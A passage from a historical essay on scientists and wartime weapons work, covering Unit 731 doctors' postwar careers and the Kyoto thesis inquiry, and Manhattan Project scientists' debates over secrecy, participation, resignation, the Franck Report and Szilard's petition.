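The United States dismissed the trial as communist propaganda. The Soviets had made this easier by admitting no foreign reporters and using only Soviet judges and lawyers, and the Cold War gave them an obvious reason to embarrass the Americans. But the main findings were correct. Secret American reports from 1947 contained much the same account of the experiments, so at least some officials knew that the charge of propaganda was misleading. NHK's documentary on the unit's elite doctors (2017) used twenty-two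 hours of sound recordings from the trial, in which former members describe the experiments.

### Careers after 1945

The men who returned to Japan did well. Ryoichi Naito, Ishii's right-hand man, became president of a pharmaceutical company, and Yoshimura became president of Kyoto Prefectural University of Medicine. Between 1950 and 1952, Yoshimura published frostbite research from Manchuria in the *Japanese Journal of Physiology*, in which he openly mentioned the newborn baby. He described his adult subjects as laboratory workers, students, soldiers and labourers. Editors and readers could have asked how he had obtained them, but his career continued.

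Two more of the unit's doctors, Masahiko Takahashi and Junichi Kaneko, received doctorates from Keio and Tokyo universities after the war for theses on their work. *731 ブタイ ニ ヨル サイキンセン ト センジ・センゴ イガク* ("Germ Warfare by Unit 731 and Medicine During and After the War") links both theses to the development and use of plague-infected fleas and criticises the medical profession for never examining its own role.

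Tsuchiya attributes the silence partly to the power these men held. A young researcher who raised the subject of human experimentation might expose his own professor. A centenary history of the University of Tokyo's medical faculty, published in 1967, described American bombing in detail but left out the faculty's contribution to the war. Most Japanese did not learn of the unit until 1981, when Tsuneishi published his first major study and the novelist Seiichi Morimura a bestseller.

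Junior members were more willing to confess. Yoshio Shinozuka, a former assistant, spoke publicly about taking part in vivisection. The United States turned him away at Chicago in 1998 as a war criminal, although it had let Naito enter freely for years.

### The Kyoto thesis and the newly opened files

In 2018 a group of Japanese scholars asked Kyoto University to re-examine a doctorate it had awarded to Hirasawa, an army doctor who had served in Unit 731. Their petition, *Investigation of Conferment of the Kyoto University Medical Degree*, concerns his thesis on whether dog fleas could carry plague. The medical faculty discussed the thesis in June 1945, and the education ministry approved the degree on 26 September, several weeks after Japan's surrender. Hirasawa had already died in the war.

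The thesis's "Special Experiment" section describes infected "monkeys" complaining of headaches. The scholars told reporters that monkeys cannot report headaches and that the subjects were very probably people (Japan Press Weekly, *PhD thesis that Kyoto University accepted in 1945*, 2018). Tsuneishi had already raised this objection in a book. Hirasawa also did not name the species, although normal body temperature varies between species.

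This is strong circumstantial evidence, and another case supports it. In 1944 Kitano and the bacteriologist Shiro Kasahara published a paper in which an "ape" had a fever of 39.4°C, which Tsuchiya says is a normal temperature for apes. Kasahara later admitted to deadly experiments on people. The petitioners also say "special experiment" was a wartime term for human experimentation. If they are right, that helps explain why Kawamura called the special experiment he was offered inhumane.

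The vice-president for research ethics at first replied that the university would take the request seriously and consider what to do, Wang Huan reported on the Chinese news site Huanqiu, citing the Japanese agency Kyodo. The online petition attracted only 58 supporters. An investigation could establish what the professors who approved the thesis knew, although revoking the degree would punish nobody, since the man who held it is dead.

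In a survey of seventy years of research, published in *Medical History* in 2026, Yang and Wang find that Japanese doctors, who had largely avoided the subject until about 2000, have since published hundreds of papers on it, though interest in Japan has recently declined. The journal lists Yang at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, but Xinhua's *Chinese research urges international studies on Japan's WWII medical atrocities* (2026) also identifies him as a researcher at the Unit 731 museum in Harbin. That connection makes the survey's criticism of inflated Chinese death tolls more credible, since the museum had no obvious motive to encourage it.

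On 12 August 2026 the museum released personnel files from the unit's branch at Hailar, near the Soviet border. Xinhua reports that the files cover 156 members, of whom Soviet forces captured 145, and that a Soviet court tried four in 1950, after the main trial. A museum researcher says the army recruited men under the names of ordinary infantry units before sending them for training at Unit 731. Outside historians have yet to test the museum's interpretation, but it fits the memories of Hideo Shimizu, who joined the unit's youth corps at fourteen expecting a manufacturing job. He told the American broadcaster NPR that he was surprised to find doctors in white coats.

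In May 2025, Japan's national archives released the staff lists of Unit 1644, the sister unit in Nanjing, at the request of researchers. Such lists can help historians find surviving members and trace careers, but they do not record what each person did. The Japanese government still says it has found no evidence of experiments on Chinese prisoners. A Tokyo court found in 2002 that the army had conducted such experiments and waged biological warfare, but it rejected the Chinese plaintiffs' claims for compensation.

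## Why scientists joined the Manhattan Project, and who left or refused

Like Shiro Ishii, who pressed the Japanese army for years before it gave him a laboratory, the physicists behind the atomic bomb approached their governments on their own initiative. Many were refugees from fascism who feared that Germany would build the weapon first. Some of them tried to keep the physics secret before they asked for money.

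### The plan to withhold fission results

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled from Germany to England in 1933, was the first to think seriously about a nuclear chain reaction. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted to make money from the patent.

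When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard was living there without a job. He took his worries to Enrico Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia University from Italy, where the race laws threatened his Jewish wife. Fermi's answer to the idea of secrecy was "Nuts!" Szilard later said that they had both wanted to be conservative. Fermi took that to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, which he thought remote, while Szilard wanted to assume that it would happen and take precautions.

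A chain reaction was possible only if each splitting nucleus released more than one neutron. On 2 February Szilard wrote about this to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the main French group. In his reminiscences, published in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled proposing that nobody publish if fission did release neutrons. The letter that Weart found was much more tentative. Szilard wrote that he might send a cable in a few weeks and explained what it would be about. Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie two days later about his own experiments and did not mention secrecy. When no cable came, the French assumed Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

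The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian, Edward Teller, then argued for holding the papers back, and Fermi went along with the majority. On 31 March their friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists supported the plan, and so did a group in Washington. Niels Bohr cooperated too, although he doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion or be kept secret.

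Joliot-Curie replied in early April that he preferred to publish. Weart, who used the French group's papers and questioned one of its members, found several reasons:

- Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy.
- The group thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all, but that nuclear power might come soon. If others published first, the French could lose the money they needed to develop it.
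- They could hardly believe that everyone would keep to such a pact, which as far as they knew came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded them.
- They doubted that papers circulating in four countries would stay out of German hands.
- An American news release had wrongly stated that scientists in Washington had already announced the same discovery.

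The official American history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes the French refusal to a single American letter in the *Physical Review*. Weart's account is more convincing, and it makes the French look less stubborn.

On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. That month Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German military, and George Thomson warned the British government. The failure of Szilard's plan, which Weart calls disastrous, probably sped up the German project, but so many physicists were already working on fission that an agreement could hardly have delayed it for long.

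### The voluntary embargo of 1940

Szilard kept trying to limit publication. He held back his own paper on how to build a reactor, and suggested paying young physicists who gave up publications, since they had not yet made their names. The American government would not impose secrecy, and at a meeting in April 1940 an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves instead.

That spring Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant a reactor could use graphite. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish this, and Fermi "really lost his temper". But George Pegram, the senior physicist who had let the Columbia papers go to press a year earlier, also asked him to keep the result secret, and Fermi did.

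In June two Berkeley physicists published an important result on the elements beyond uranium, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested its publication. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was already setting up a committee under the National Research Council. Journal editors agreed to send it papers on fission, and its members decided which to withhold. Breit promised that the papers would eventually appear with their original dates. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the cyclotron laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit he would have opposed such a scheme six months earlier. By then the French army was collapsing, and within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission. Smyth stresses that the arrangement was entirely voluntary.

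Weart thinks publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war, because it could have kept the German physicists from wrongly ruling out graphite. The result would certainly have helped them build a reactor, but it is less likely to have given them a bomb, since the industrial effort as a whole deterred the German army. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold a paper predicting that reactors would produce a new element, later called plutonium, that could undergo fission. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had much the same idea in Berlin within two months.

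The computer scientist Boaz Barak notes in *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* (2023) that physicists in Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan saw that their American colleagues had stopped publishing in journals and guessed why.

### The Einstein letter and the Frisch-Peierls memorandum

While Szilard was trying to keep fission research out of the journals, he was also trying to interest the American government in it. In July 1939 he and Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian physicist, went to see Albert Einstein, whose name would carry weight with President Franklin Roosevelt. Einstein signed the resulting letter, dated 2 August, but Szilard probably wrote it, according to the annotated collection *Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* (1997).

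In his letter, Einstein described nuclear energy as likely and bombs as "conceivable", though "much less certain". He warned that a single bomb carried by boat might destroy a whole port. His evidence of German interest was thin. In the text reproduced by the Carnegie Endowment (2005), he wrote that he understood Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and he mentioned uranium research at a Berlin institute where Weizsäcker worked.

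The outbreak of war delayed delivery of Einstein's letter until mid-October, according to the editors' notes to *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*. Roosevelt then appointed a committee on uranium under Lyman Briggs, the head of the Bureau of Standards. The army and navy gave it $6,000 in February 1940. By November 1941 the government had approved sixteen uranium projects worth about $300,000, when the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology alone had a budget of several million dollars.

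Einstein later called the letter "the greatest mistake" of his life. He was probably too hard on himself. According to Smyth, a review by the National Academy of Sciences, pressure from American physicists and optimistic reports from Britain led to the decision in late 1941 to expand the work.

The British optimism began with two more refugees, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who calculated in Birmingham that a bomb would need far less uranium-235 than other physicists had assumed. In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, they told the government that they did not feel competent to discuss strategy, but they went on to discuss it in detail. They thought no structure could withstand the bomb. They also warned that the wind would spread its radioactivity, so Britain could probably not use the bomb "without killing large numbers of civilians", which might make it "unsuitable as a weapon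 for use by this country".

They recommended building the bomb anyway. They argued that no shelter would protect a population against a German bomb, so the best reply was "a counter-threat with a similar bomb". Britain should start at once, even if it never meant to attack with the weapon. They had no information that anyone in Germany had thought of the idea, and admitted it would be hard to find out.

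The Frisch-Peierls memorandum contains one of the earliest statements of nuclear deterrence. It is also one of the few early documents from the weapons programmes in this history in which the inventors raised the killing of civilians as an objection. But Frisch and Peierls did not say what should happen to the bomb if Germany turned out not to have one, and they had no control over that. Both later worked at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed and built the bombs.

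### University contracts and Fieser's napalm

The American government organised most of its wartime science through contracts. From June 1940 the National Defense Research Committee, under the engineer Vannevar Bush, paid universities and firms for specific projects. Its first uranium contract, signed that November, gave Columbia $40,000. A larger body, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, took over the system in 1941. It signed more than 2,200 contracts, according to NBER's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* (2020). More than 800 went to non-profit institutions, mostly universities, and cost over $330 million, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982).

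Under a contract, a professor could work on a weapon in his own laboratory, with his own assistants, and remain a civilian. Van H. Manning had wanted a similar arrangement for his gas chemists in 1918, when the army took them over.

Louis Fieser, an organic chemist at Harvard, shows how easily a scientist could move from one weapon to another. Harvard's president, James Conant, who had worked on gas in the First World War, was helping to run the research effort and needed someone to study a new explosive. Fieser volunteered, but his superiors then switched him to poison gas, which he disliked. "I swallowed my pride and took the assignment," he told Lemann (1973), in *Napalm's Daddy 31 Years Later*. While waiting for safety equipment, he became interested in incendiaries, and his superiors let him switch again. This work led to napalm, a jellied fuel that sticks to whatever it burns.

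Harvard's code name for Fieser's incendiary project was "Anonymous Research No. 4". *Napalm, Birthed in Harvard's Basement* (Doan-Nguyen) reports that the contract was worth $359,125 and that Harvard kept paying Fieser's salary although he had stopped teaching. Fieser kept the work secret from his wife Mary, with whom he wrote dozens of papers. On 4 July 1942 he set off a napalm bomb in a flooded sports field beside the university's business school. People were playing tennis about fifty feet away, according to *History of napalm origins at Harvard* (Neer, 2013).

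American aircraft went on to burn 64 Japanese cities with napalm, which killed more people than the atomic bombs did. Fieser said in 1973 that his group had thought only of buildings and "never thought of any anti-personnel use". This is hard to believe, because he designed a tiny napalm bomb that the military planned to attach to bats, which would roost in Japanese houses. The tests used model German and Japanese homes with furniture, bedding and children's toys. He may not have imagined soldiers aiming napalm at people, as they did in Vietnam, but he must have known that people would be inside the houses.

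In 1972 Fieser asked President Richard Nixon to seek an international ban on napalm, though he still did not regret inventing it. "Why should the investigator be called on to rule on the uses?" he asked Lemann. Yet he had made such a judgment himself. He had considered gas inhumane before he worked on it, but had not treated that as a reason to refuse.

### Recruitment and secrecy

Barak notes that the Manhattan Project eventually employed more than 100,000 people and cost about $2 billion. Recruiters could tell scientists little about the work before they accepted, though a physicist who knew about fission could often guess its purpose. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, recalled in 1954 that almost everyone there had known the work might decide the war and would become part of history.

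General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, wanted each person to know only what their job required. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the army built huge plants to separate uranium, most workers did not learn what they were making until August 1945, so they had no opportunity to object before then.

Scientists at Los Alamos knew much more because Oppenheimer persuaded Groves to let them discuss technical problems freely inside the fence, which they could not have solved otherwise. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team, told Martin Sherwin in *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* (1989) about evening meetings of twenty or more people, sometimes including Bohr and Oppenheimer. He said they talked about politics, such as whether to divide Germany after the war, but rarely about what would happen to the bomb.

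When younger scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago wanted to discuss the bomb's consequences, the army ordered them to meet only in twos and threes, according to *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002). They held seminars anyway. One of them, John Simpson, did not know that senior colleagues were already debating the same questions. Secrecy therefore made it harder for people with doubts to find one another.

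### Rotblat's departure

Rotblat had thought of the bomb early in 1939 and put the idea out of his mind. That August he visited Warsaw and asked his former professor, Ludwik Wertenstein, whether he should work on it. Wertenstein found no errors in the calculations. He said he would not do such work himself, but left the decision to Rotblat's conscience. Germany's rapid conquest of Poland persuaded Rotblat to go ahead. He proposed the research to James Chadwick, his head of department at Liverpool, reasoning that only a British bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one.

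Rotblat reached Los Alamos in early 1944. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay he wrote in 1985, describes a dinner that March at which Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union. Soviet soldiers were dying in huge numbers to defeat Germany, and Rotblat felt that he was betraying an ally. He admitted in the essay that he was not sure of Groves's exact words, and in 1989 he told Sherwin that Groves had called this one purpose of the project, which is a weaker claim. Rotblat also talked to Bohr, who expected a nuclear arms race after the war.

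Rotblat told Sherwin that he decided to leave after Chadwick told him in October 1944 that Germany was not working on a bomb. When Chadwick passed on Rotblat's request to leave, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick file of allegations that Rotblat planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat showed that many of the details were invented, but he had broken a security rule by meeting a woman in Santa Fe, although he had Chadwick's permission. The intelligence chief let him go on condition that he not tell anyone why. The official reason was that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

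His colleagues gave him a farewell party without knowing why he was leaving. His departure did not slow the project, and because he kept his promise, it could not lead anyone else to reconsider.

### Why the others stayed

Rotblat later asked why other scientists who had joined because of Germany did not leave too. The reason he heard most often was scientific curiosity. People wanted to know whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others put off the debate until the end of the war because they believed the bomb would save American lives in the fight against Japan. A few agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared for their careers. Rotblat wrote that all of these scientists were a minority with a social conscience, and that the majority were content to let others decide how to use their work.

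Other participants partly confirm this. Richard Feynman, who had been a young theorist at Los Alamos, said ruefully late in life that in the rush he had forgotten to think about why he had joined. Robert Wilson, who led Rotblat's group, also looked back with regret and said that leaving when Germany surrendered had not been in the air. Both men describe momentum more than curiosity. Neither supports Rotblat's harsh view of the majority, though Rotblat had talked with colleagues about their reasons both before he announced his decision and much later.

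The comparison with Rotblat is also a little unfair to his colleagues. Sherwin, a historian of the bomb, was surprised by Rotblat's date of October 1944, because the Allied mission that searched for German nuclear research found its decisive evidence only later that year, and the news took even longer to reach Los Alamos. Rotblat replied that Chadwick received intelligence that other scientists did not. If he was right, most of his colleagues could not have made the same choice at the same time. By May 1945, though, everyone knew that Germany had surrendered, and the work sped up.

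Byers suggests that scientists in Chicago had time to think about the consequences because they had largely solved their main technical problems by 1944, while those at Los Alamos were racing to finish. This fits the later petitions, whose support came mostly from Chicago, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Chicago also had senior scientists, such as Szilard and James Franck, who encouraged discussion.

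Groves did not think the project depended on Germany. On 27 March 1945 he recorded a conversation in which he and the undersecretary of war agreed that Germany's defeat would "remove the race element" but not the need to go ahead. He also worried that abandoning the bomb would ruin the reputations of everyone who had authorised it.

### Whether Rotblat was the only one

*Retrospective*, Holdren's obituary of Joseph Rotblat, calls him the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds after it became clear that Germany would not succeed in building a bomb. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (Underwood, 2013) also calls him the only scientist to walk out, but finds that papers in the archive are inconsistent with parts of his account. In *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, his biographer Brown (2025) writes that the circumstances of his departure were "far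 more complicated than the moralistic account" of 1985, "but no less noble".

The claim is probably true as Holdren words it. After Hiroshima, many of the project's scientists campaigned for control of the bomb, and anyone who had resigned on principle would have had good reason to mention it then. Still, a second scientist could have left with an equally good cover story. The phrase "moral grounds" also needs qualifying, because Rotblat did not object to building a bomb to deter Hitler, and he was genuinely worried about his wife, who did not survive the war. He wrote in 1985 that he was not an absolute pacifist and could not guarantee that he would act differently another time.

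Joseph Rotblat suffered little for leaving. Chadwick was glad to have him back in Liverpool, where Rotblat led the physics department's recovery. After Hiroshima, Rotblat decided to campaign against nuclear weapons and move into medical physics. He shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

### Those who declined

A few scientists never joined. Wertenstein was one, although only Rotblat reports his refusal, and nobody had offered him a job. A shell killed him in Budapest near the end of the war.

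Lise Meitner, who had helped to explain fission, was living in Sweden when the British invited her to join their team in 1943. She declined, and her biographers report that she wanted nothing to do with a bomb. The offer was hard to refuse because she was isolated and unhappy in Stockholm, and accepting would have reunited her with Frisch and other friends. Franco Rasetti, Fermi's closest collaborator in Rome, had moved to Quebec and also turned down an invitation to work on the project. He later wrote bitterly about physicists who had worked on weapons, and he spent much of the rest of his career studying fossils and plants. Both were civilians in countries where nobody could order them to take part, and the project recruited other physicists instead.

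Pyotr Kapitsa, a leading Soviet physicist, left the Soviet bomb project without objecting to the bomb itself, though he is often listed with scientists who did. He joined the committee in charge of the project in August 1945 and asked Joseph Stalin that autumn to release him. In his letters he complained that Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief who ran the committee, did not respect scientists, and he argued that the Soviet Union should find its own cheaper route instead of copying the Americans. He may have had moral doubts that he could not safely put in a letter to Stalin, but the letters do not show them. Stalin let him leave the project, and in 1946 the government removed him from his institute.

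### Whether the race was a mistake

Germany gave up its attempt at a bomb in 1942, just as the American project was becoming enormous. Some writers have since argued that the Allied scientists were competing with a German effort that had already ended. On this view, their main achievement was to bring about nuclear weapons sooner, perhaps by as much as ten years, because no government would have spent so much on them in peacetime, and they should have confirmed that Germany was pursuing a bomb before racing to build one.

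The usual reply is that the scientists could not have known the state of German work on a bomb. This is convincing for the early years. Germany had a uranium project from 1939, and by April 1940 the American uranium committee had heard that a large part of a Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin was devoted to it. Fritz Houtermans sent a warning about the German work in 1941, and Bohr believed after his talk with Heisenberg that Germany was working hard on a bomb. Nobody sent a similar message when the Germans gave up. Frisch and Peierls had also pointed out that a separation plant might be too small to attract attention.

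Fear of a German bomb was a weaker reason to work on the project in its later years. By 1944 the Americans had learned how much industry a bomb required, which earlier estimates had gotten wrong. Rotblat told Sherwin that when he saw the scale of the effort, he concluded that Germany could not be doing the same while fighting on several fronts. His colleagues had much of the same evidence. But he could not be certain, because the Germans might have found a method that needed less industry. If the Allies had stopped and Germany had built a bomb, Hitler would have had the only one.

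It is also hard to say what would have happened without the project. Barak thinks the bomb would have come several years later, and that several countries would probably have built it at about the same time. He points out that much of the cost came from the hurry, and that other countries later built the bomb for far less. Both his estimate and the longer one of ten years are guesses. A delay might have given governments time to agree on controls, or it might have produced several nuclear powers at once with no agreement.

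Better intelligence in 1942 might have led more scientists to refuse or resign, but it would probably not have ended the project. The committee that oversaw the project discussed the first target on 5 May 1943, when most of the project's scientists still believed they were racing Germany. It favoured a concentration of Japanese ships, partly because the Japanese were less likely than the Germans to learn how to make a bomb from one that failed to explode.

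## The Franck Report, the Chicago poll and the Szilard petition

In the spring of 1945, when Germany was close to defeat and the bomb was almost ready, scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago began trying to influence how the American government would use it. They tried private approaches, then a formal report, then a petition to the president. None of these changed the decision, but they left a fuller record of organised dissent by scientists than exists for any other weapons programme of the period.

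### Why the dissent began in Chicago

By 1944 the laboratory's scientists had built the first reactor, designed the much larger ones that made plutonium at Hanford in Washington State, and worked out how to extract the plutonium. The urgent work had moved elsewhere, so they had time to think about the future, including their own prospects.

That year a committee under Zay Jeffries, a metallurgist from industry, wrote a long prospectus on peacetime nuclear research. Eilbert (2025) shows in *Nucleonics* that much of the discussion was about who would pay for this research and who would control it. Lothar Nordheim, a theoretical physicist, worried about private monopolies and wanted basic research freed from the army's restrictions on sharing results. He expected scientists to be the only group after the war with "real information and no direct bias". This was naive, since nuclear scientists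 had much to gain from generous funding and less secrecy. Robert Mulliken, who drafted the prospectus, later signed Szilard's petition.

Eilbert also warns that historians using the Chicago archives are inclined to attribute the dissent to individual conscience, because so much of the evidence is private papers that the scientists donated. Professional grievances clearly played a part. But several of the leaders were refugees, and they, James Franck especially, had strong personal reasons to worry about what governments do with science.

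Franck volunteered for the German army in 1914. An officer told him he could attend officers' training school if he accepted baptism, and Franck, who was Jewish, asked whether being baptised against his convictions would make him a better officer. He became a lieutenant anyway and won the Iron Cross First Class, according to The Forward's *The Man Who Out-Sainted Einstein*. He served with Haber's gas troops on both fronts until he caught dysentery in Russia. He then joined the mask tests at Haber's institute, according to his grandson Frank von Hippel in Physics Today's *James Franck*. His friend Niels Bohr harshly criticised him for joining the gas unit, and Franck came to regret it deeply, according to The Atlantic's *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity*.

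After giving up his chair at Göttingen in 1933, Franck worked with Bohr in Copenhagen and then settled in the United States. He joined the Metallurgical Laboratory in 1942 and ran its chemistry division. He accepted the job on the condition that, if the United States came close to having a bomb before any other country, he could give his views on its use to someone at the highest level of government.

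### Szilard, Byrnes and the Interim Committee

Szilard acted first, writing a memorandum for President Roosevelt in March 1945 which warned that an enemy could smuggle atomic bombs ashore along the American coast, hide them in cities and set them off later. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt asking him to see Szilard, but Roosevelt died on 12 April with the letter unopened on his desk.

Szilard then tried to reach Harry Truman, the new president, and got an appointment with James Byrnes, whom Truman was about to make secretary of state. Szilard went to argue for an international agreement. Byers quotes his recollection that Byrnes was worried about Soviet control of eastern Europe and thought the bomb would make the Russians "more manageable". Szilard told his companions afterwards that the world would be better off if he had been born in America and become secretary of state, and Byrnes had been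 born in Hungary and become a physicist.

Meanwhile Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had set up an Interim Committee to advise on atomic policy. The members of its Scientific Panel were Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Arthur Compton, the physicist who directed the Metallurgical Laboratory. On 1 June the committee agreed that the United States should use the bomb on a Japanese war plant surrounded by workers' homes, as soon as possible and without warning.

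Compton briefed his staff in Chicago the next day. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), he told them what the committee had decided. Byers thinks he told them that the committee existed but not that it would recommend immediate use. The report Franck and his colleagues then wrote fits her version better, because they discussed a surprise attack on Japan as one possibility among several and hoped the new committee had recognised the political problems.

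### The forecast of an arms race

Franck chaired a committee of seven, which included Szilard, the chemist Glenn Seaborg and the biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch. Rabinowitch wrote most of the report and later credited Franck and Szilard with its emphasis on not using the bomb against Japan. The committee finished it on 11 June.

In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) first asked why scientists should give political advice at all. They wrote that earlier scientists could disclaim direct responsibility for how others used their discoveries, but that nuclear weapons were too dangerous for scientists to do the same. They also knew of a danger that almost nobody else had heard of, and thought this obliged them to speak.

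They then considered four ways in which the United States might keep itself safe without an international agreement:

- **Secrecy.** British scientists already knew most of the science, French scientists could catch up quickly, and Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts in 1940. Secrecy would protect the country for a few years at most.
- **Control of uranium.** The western powers held the largest known deposits, but the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land and probably had its own.
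- **A larger arsenal.** American industry could build more and better bombs than anyone else. But a weaker enemy who feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first, and a few bombs in the right places could cripple the country.
- **Dispersal.** The government could scatter factories and people so widely that no area of 500 square miles was worth attacking. The committee admitted that this would be staggeringly difficult, and a dictatorship could do it more easily.

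The Franck Report concluded that only an international agreement with real inspection could prevent a nuclear arms race. Without one, the race would be "on in earnest not later than the morning after our first demonstration". The report estimated that other countries would need three or four years to overcome America's head start and eight to ten to draw level.

This was a good forecast. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, whereas Groves had thought it might take as long as twenty. Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project, whom the committee did not know about, shortened the time somewhat. But the committee's reasoning did not depend on spies, and Britain had its own bomb by 1952.

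### The case for a demonstration

The committee wanted the United States to reveal the bomb by exploding it in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations, which then meant the countries allied against Germany and Japan. America could then tell the world, "You see what weapon we had but did not use." The committee thought a surprise attack on Japan would make it very hard to persuade other governments that the United States wanted to abolish such weapons.

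Franck and his colleagues would have accepted using the bomb on Japan later if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum. But they argued that if an agreement seemed unlikely, even a demonstration might be a mistake, because it would start the arms race before the United States had built up its lead.

Nearly all these reasons were political. The historian Kirstein's *False Dissenters* (2001) describes them as tactical, not ethical, and the committee's comparison with poison gas supports him. The United States had large stocks of unused gas, and polls showed that the public would disapprove of using it even to shorten the war against Japan. The committee expected people who understood atomic bombs to feel the same way about them. But it attributed the public's disgust at gas to an "irrational element in mass psychology", arguing that gas was no more inhuman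 than bombs and bullets. Haldane had made the same argument in 1925. The committee's chairman had taken part in gas warfare himself.

Even so, the scientists may have had moral reasons that they left out because they were writing for officials who would decide on grounds of national interest. One sentence also went further than the rest, and army censors removed it before the report was published in 1946. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, deciphered it in the original. The scientists feared that an early, unannounced use of the bomb might make other nations see the United States as a "nascent Germany", although Wellerstein is not quite certain of the word "nascent". The sentence contained no technical secret. The censors also cut a passage saying that the way the world first learned of the bomb might be fateful.

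The committee's case was weakest on the war itself. It doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will to fight, since conventional bombing had already burned most of the large cities, but it said little about how many people would die if the war went on. When Compton sent the report to Washington on 12 June, he warned that delay would prolong the war and lead to more deaths, and complained that the committee had not mentioned the lives the bomb might save. The report did mention them, but only to say that the loss of international trust might outweigh them, and it gave no estimate of either.

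### The Scientific Panel's reply

Four days later, in *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (1945), Compton, Lawrence and colleagues reported that scientists disagreed about how to use the bomb. Some wanted a purely technical demonstration because they hoped to outlaw atomic weapons. Others wanted immediate military use to save American lives, and cared more about preventing war than about eliminating one weapon. The panel leaned towards the second view. Its members could propose no demonstration likely to end the war, and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

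The panel also recommended telling Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon before using it, and asking how they could cooperate. Truman largely did not follow this advice. At Potsdam in July he told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force.

The panel's four members ended by denying any special competence in political, social or military problems, although they had given military advice. Frisch and Peierls had also done both in 1940.

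Franck wanted a demonstration for America's allies, so that they would trust the United States after the war. Yoshida and von Hippel (2016) point out in *Why the United States Did Not Demonstrate the Bomb's Power* that the panel instead considered a demonstration for the Japanese government and judged the idea by whether it would bring surrender.

Yoshida and von Hippel also consider whether a demonstration for Japan could have worked. A bomb over the middle of Tokyo Bay at night would have caused no damage on land. Few officials would have seen the fireball, which would have faded to a tenth of its peak brightness in about eight seconds, and the explosion would have left nothing for them to inspect. A forest within fifty kilometres of Tokyo would have been a better target, because the blast would have flattened and burned trees over an area three kilometres across. They think this might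 have affected Japan's leaders as much as the destruction of two distant cities did, particularly if the Soviet attack on Manchuria mattered more to the surrender than either bomb. This is possible, but the Japanese army played down even Hiroshima and could have dismissed a burned forest more easily. American officials also worried that the bomb might fail during a demonstration, and they had very few to spare.

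### Two versions of the petition

After the panel's reply, Szilard gave up on official reports. He expected the government to use the bomb whatever the scientists wrote, but he wanted as many of them as possible to record their moral objections. In his cover letter of 4 July 1945 he compared their position with that of ordinary Germans. Many people blamed Germans for not protesting against their government's crimes, although those who protested would have risked their freedom or their lives. The scientists risked only their superiors' displeasure, he argued, so they had less excuse for keeping quiet.

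Szilard wrote two main versions of his petition to Truman, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945). In the first, he called atomic bombs "a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities" and added that American aircraft were already bombing Japanese cities by methods the American public had condemned when Germany used them on England. Fifty-nine people in Chicago signed this version. He then rewrote the petition to win more support, and removed both passages.

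| | 3 July | 17 July |
|---|---|---|
| Request to the president | Do not use atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war" | Do not use them unless Japan has refused surrender terms published in detail; even then, weigh the moral responsibilities |
| If Japan refuses fair terms | The United States might have to re-examine its position | The United States might find itself forced to use the bomb |
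| Main argument | The growing ruthlessness of bombing | The danger to all cities after the war, and America's duty of restraint |
| Signatures in Chicago | 59 | 70, including Szilard |

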